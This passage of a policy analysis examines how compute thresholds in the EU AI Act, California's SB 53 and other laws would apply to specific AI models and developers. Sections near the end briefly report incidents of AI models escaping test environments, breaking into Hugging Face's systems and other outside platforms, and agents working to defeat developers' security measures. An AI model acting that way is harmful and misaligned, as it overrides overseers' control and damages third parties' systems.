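By this measure, a developer whose method is five times as efficient as a rival's needs a fifth of the compute to match it. Epoch AI says existing estimates of efficiency gains range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. At those rates, the same compute becomes between 2.3 and about 11 times as effective over 17 months.

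About 17 months separate Grok 4 from McCandlish's statement. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 would be equivalent to a mid-2025 model trained with between 2.3 × 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, depending on the rate of efficiency improvement. Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 falls within that range, so the model trained with less compute could plausibly be either weaker or stronger than Grok 4. Inflection-2 and Pangu Ultra are also about 17 months apart, which is why their nearly equal training totals are weak evidence of their relative abilities. These calculations use industry-wide rates, and an unusually efficient developer could do better.

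The link between loss and capability has also weakened. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), on the same day as McCandlish's statement. The Kaplan paper responded to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories use loss to set common limits on their progress. Kaplan wrote that loss predicts well how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems through trial and error. Two models with the same pretraining and loss can therefore end up with very different abilities.

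Compute still matters. McCandlish calls it an important foundation of AI development, and with the same methods a larger run should give a better model. By Nesov's guessed numbers, if Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and new methods have since tripled efficiency, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, far more than most companies can afford. A start-up that uses published methods and 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 will probably produce a weaker model than Anthropic could with the same amount of compute, so Sacks may well be right about many of the models just above 10^25 FLOP. But both models would have the same FLOP total, so a regulator would have to test them to tell which one was over-included.

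## Which of the counted models the laws would cover

Each of these laws has conditions besides training compute. The EU's AI Act applies only to general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 only to foundation models. Anthropic's proposed federal bill would apply the 10^25 threshold only to large developers. The EU could presume systemic risk for all 33 models on Epoch AI's list, but only two of the 25 with a numerical estimate exceed California's threshold.

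### The EU's test for a general-purpose model

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model must show "significant generality", handle a wide range of tasks, and be usable in many different products. These criteria are hard to check, so the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines say that a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech), images from text, or video from text. The Act's preamble gives a billion parameters as a sign of generality, and training a model of that size on a large amount of data typically takes about 10^23 FLOP.

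The Commission put language first because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It also includes image and video generators because a model that can produce almost any picture or scene a user describes can serve many purposes, though it concedes that these generators usually have a narrower range of uses.

All 33 models meet the rule of thumb. Thirty of them generate text, and Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 generate video from text. Doubts about whether the video generators exceed 10^25 FLOP hardly matter to this test, since even ByteDance's small Seaweed-7B used about nine times the required 10^23 FLOP. So the Commission would normally treat Sora and Veo as general-purpose, although they produce only one kind of output.

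The rule of thumb has exceptions. The Commission describes several hypothetical models, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, that would fall outside the Act's definition. Some can generate speech, text or images, but only for one task, such as transcribing recordings, reading text aloud, sharpening pictures or filling in their missing parts, or writing songs. Others play chess or video games, or model the weather, and generate none of the listed outputs. The table applies the same reasoning to models from the earlier counts.

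| Model | Meets the rule of thumb? | Likely status in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and the models behind them | Yes | General-purpose |
| Metabrain | Yes | General-purpose, unless it can handle only a few oil-industry tasks |
| Sora, Veo 2, Veo 3 | Yes | General-purpose |
| AlphaProof | Yes, because the Commission counts code as text | Outside, because it only writes proofs |
| Whisper | No, too little compute | Outside |
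| Evo 2, ESM3 | No, they generate DNA or proteins | Outside |
| AlphaGo Zero, GraphCast | No, wrong kind of output | Outside |
| Meta's GEM, Tesla's driving models | No, wrong kind of output | Outside |

The laws would not cover most narrow models, however much compute they used. If Tesla has trained a driving model with 10^26 FLOP, the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models don't apply to it. This exclusion answers much of the criticism that a compute threshold will catch scientific and industrial models, but it means dangerous biology models would not be covered either. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing a systemic risk, but only if the model is general-purpose.

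The guidelines do not bind developers. They explain how the Commission will interpret the Act when enforcing it, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer who thinks a video generator is too narrow to be general-purpose could therefore argue this in court and might win.

### The presumption of systemic risk

Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the model's training data and have a copyright policy. Most must also write technical documentation. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore carries systemic risk. Its provider must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. If Sora took 2 × 10^25 FLOP rather than 8 × 10^24, the only difference is that OpenAI has these extra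 duties for it.

The threshold matters more to developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, because above it they lose any exemption from the documentation duties and also take on the systemic-risk duties.

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training begins. The notification includes the provider's compute estimate, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the provider calculated it. The Commission therefore has a compute estimate for any video generator that its provider has reported this way, while outsiders are trying to guess the figure from preference tests.

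The provider can contest the presumption in the same notification by arguing that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof. The obvious argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so the standard rises as models improve. It considers test scores, the model's design and data, and how far the compute exceeds the threshold.

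The provider of a weak general model should have a good case under this procedure. Inflection AI, for example, could argue that Inflection-2 only just reaches 10^25 FLOP and performs far worse than current models. xAI could not plausibly argue the same for Grok-3, which is at 46 times the threshold.

It is harder to guess how the Commission would treat a video generator. Google could argue that Veo, unlike the most advanced models, cannot write software or answer questions about biology. The Commission could reply that Veo is one of the most advanced video generators, and that convincing fake footage can do harm on a large scale. The Act's definition leaves open whether to compare Veo with other video generators or with every general-purpose model. If the right comparison is with every general-purpose model, Google's argument seems stronger.

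Contesting the presumption may not be worth the trouble, though. The provider's duties continue until the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the arguments. The Commission will not accept safeguards as grounds for exemption, since a model that needs them still poses the risk. Even a provider that succeeds must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. A company that expects to replace a model within a year might well decide to comply instead.

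### Which of the 33 have to comply, and when

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission says models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Epoch AI published its list in June 2025, so this grace period applies to nearly every model on it, including the three video generators. It also applies to Grok 4, released in July 2025. Of the 35 known models, only GPT-5 clearly came out too late for the grace period, by less than a week.

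Even GPT-5's status is arguable, because the Commission treats further training by the same developer as part of the same model. If OpenAI built GPT-5 on an earlier model, it could say that GPT-5 is part of a model that was already on the market. If OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, all three would count as one model under the same rule, which would leave 31 models on the list.

Newer video generators may have no grace period. Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 came out in autumn 2025. If either took more than 10^25 FLOP to train and began with a new pre-training run, its developer should already be complying. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and have a model withdrawn, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

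The Act also applies only to models that companies supply in the EU. Aramco built Metabrain for its own business, ByteDance and Huawei sell their language models mainly in China, and Meta had not finished Llama 4 Behemoth when Epoch AI published its list. If none of these four models reaches the EU market, 29 of the 33 remain, including all three video generators.

The Act may not cover unreleased models, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article by the lawyer Zhang Ying, argues that this exclusion leaves it unclear whether the Act's duties applied to an unreleased OpenAI model that escaped from a test in summer 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Commission's guidelines suggest a wider reading, since they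 start a model's lifecycle at the beginning of pre-training, but a company could dispute that reading.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The first, California's SB 53, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad set of data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

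SB 53 covers frontier models regardless of their developer's revenue. Any developer of a frontier model must publish a report when it releases a new one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report on the risks of using its models in-house.

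The models known to be above SB 53's compute threshold are Grok-3, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4 and probably GPT-4.5. All four are general language models, and their developers easily meet the revenue test. Some of the eight models without an estimate could also be above the threshold. The video generators among them, such as Sora and Veo, are unlikely to be, because reaching it would have taken more than 30 times as much compute as Movie Gen appears to have used.

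A video generator of that size might be exempt anyway. Its training data would be broad, but lawyers could disagree about whether a model that produces only video has general output, and the statute has no examples like the Commission's to help them decide.

New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so it would cover the same models on the list. Illinois has a similar law, which according to Huxiu expressly covers both developing and deploying a model.

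California accepted that a line this high would leave out some models that might turn out to be dangerous. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a legislative finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need another law. The scope is still under discussion. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

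### A 10^25 line for large developers only

Anthropic's proposed federal bill has the same 10^25 FLOP threshold as the AI Act, but applies it only to large developers. This partly addresses David Sacks's worry about small firms, while keeping the threshold low enough to include efficient models like those Sam McCandlish described.

A law that measured size as California does, with a threshold of $500 million in revenue, would clearly cover nine of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list. Inflection AI, Mistral and Zhipu AI might fall below the threshold, though any of them could pass it if it grew quickly enough.

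A size limit would therefore remove at most the six models these three companies made. All six are general models trained with far less compute than the largest ones. The three video generators would stay, unless the law also covered only general models and defined "general" more strictly than the Commission does. Their share of the list would rise slightly, from 9% to 11%. Limiting a law to large developers protects small companies but does not exclude narrow models, because the companies that can afford to train a narrow model of this size are nearly always large.

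Congress has other proposals to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious frontier AI bills: a draft SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

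A licensing rule like that would make mistakes about scope more serious. SB 53 requires a developer whose harmless model exceeds the threshold to publish some documents, whereas a licensing rule could require it to keep the model off the market until a regulator had examined it. A threshold that is tolerable for reporting may therefore be far too low for licensing.

### The count by developer

Counting companies gives a better idea of the burden than counting models, because a company with one model above the threshold has already hired the people and set up the procedures that the rules require. The table lists the 12 developers in order of their largest numerical estimate.

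| Developer | Models on the list | Largest estimate (10^25 FLOP) | Estimates above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2 | 46 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 15 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 8, including Sora | 6.4 | 0 |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Google | 6, including Veo 2 and Veo 3 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Zhipu AI | 2 | 3.6 | 0 |
| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Mistral | 2 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |
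| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Inflection AI | 2 | 1.0 | 0 |

The three video generators belong to OpenAI and Google, which together have 11 general models on the list. Removing the video generators would cut the number of models from 33 to 30 and leave the number of developers at 12. No company is on the list only because it trained a narrow model, unless Metabrain counts as one.

OpenAI and Google would still have some extra work. The AI Act requires separate documentation and a separate risk assessment for each model, and testing a video generator for dangerous abilities differs from testing a chatbot. But the European Commission lets a provider use one copyright policy for all its models and accepts that models can share some safeguards. Much of what Google does to protect Gemini from theft, for instance, should also protect Veo. The added cost is probably small for a company of that size.

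Excluding below-frontier models would change the count much more than excluding video generators, which would remove three models and no developers. Seven of the 12 developers have only models that used less than a tenth of Grok-3's compute: Zhipu AI, ByteDance, Mistral, Nvidia, Aramco, Huawei and Inflection AI. A rule that excluded these seven would remove ten models. Meta would be an eighth if its unfinished Behemoth were not counted.

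These figures probably overstate the burden on companies that lag behind. Nvidia and ByteDance in particular have had plenty of time and hardware since June 2025 to train something larger, and they, Huawei and Aramco can easily afford to comply. The cost might matter for Inflection AI, Mistral and Zhipu AI, which would each have to build a compliance programme from nothing for one or two models that are well behind the best. The argument about over-inclusion is strongest for these three companies, and it does not depend on their models being narrow.

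### Proposals to raise the EU threshold

Mistral is the only developer on the list from an EU country. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to reduce the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Some experts also wanted the threshold revised, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, whose concern is safety.

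The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators. In July 2025 it planned to brief the member states that September. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to a change by April 2026, even though observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. Epoch AI had concluded from its own projections that a regulator with a compute threshold has to either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

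The effect of a higher threshold depends a lot on how high it is. The table uses the 25 numerical estimates from June 2025.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models above it | Developers with a model above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25, two of them just at the line | 12 |
| 2.5 × 10^25 | 12 | 6 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 4, with two more on the line | 4 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 2 |

The estimates are too rough to take these counts literally, but the pattern is clear enough. Raising the threshold to 2.5 × 10^25 would exempt both of Mistral's models and half the developers. Raising it to 10^26, as the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre suggested, would leave two of the listed models covered. It would exempt GPT-5 and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, which are among the models regulators most want to examine.

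The Commission could still include such models, because it can designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk whatever its compute, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. But the Commission would have to justify each designation, whereas the current rule requires the provider to show that its model is harmless. Keeping the threshold low and accepting good arguments from developers of weak models seems better, provided the Commission decides those cases quickly.

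Outsiders cannot easily see how the present threshold works in practice. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, but it does not appear to have done so by early September 2026. That month, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

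In late August 2026, the Commission confirmed that it had sent its first formal requests for information, which concerned systemic risk. Huxiu reported that they went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but that the Commission did not name them all. Some recipients may have no model above 10^25 FLOP, so this count can't replace the official list, but it suggests that Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 12 developers is well out of date.

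### California's November 2026 report

California has moved towards covering more models. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws in September 2026. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cites apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products. It also cites AI agents that worked to defeat their developers' security measures.

The resulting report came out on 18 November. The official announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, Zhang mentions that Claude and Meta's Muse Spark got into outside systems during evaluations.

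SB 53 does not treat a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP as a frontier model. Some of these models may well have been below that threshold, since McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were. But the announcement doesn't break down its count of incidents by training compute, so the incidents are only weak evidence that California's threshold is in the wrong place, though they are good evidence that current models can do serious damage.

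The report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also proposes giving the state the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

If lawmakers took "all AI companies" literally, the baseline standards would apply regardless of compute, to a start-up with a small protein model as well as to OpenAI. That would be far more over-inclusive than any 10^25 FLOP threshold. The legislature will more likely write a narrower definition, perhaps with lighter duties for smaller developers. These are still only proposals, though Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI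 Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without identifying details, starting on 1 January 2027. These summaries will be of limited help in deciding where to put the threshold, because developers only have to report incidents involving frontier models. A developer whose model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train would not have to report a similar incident.
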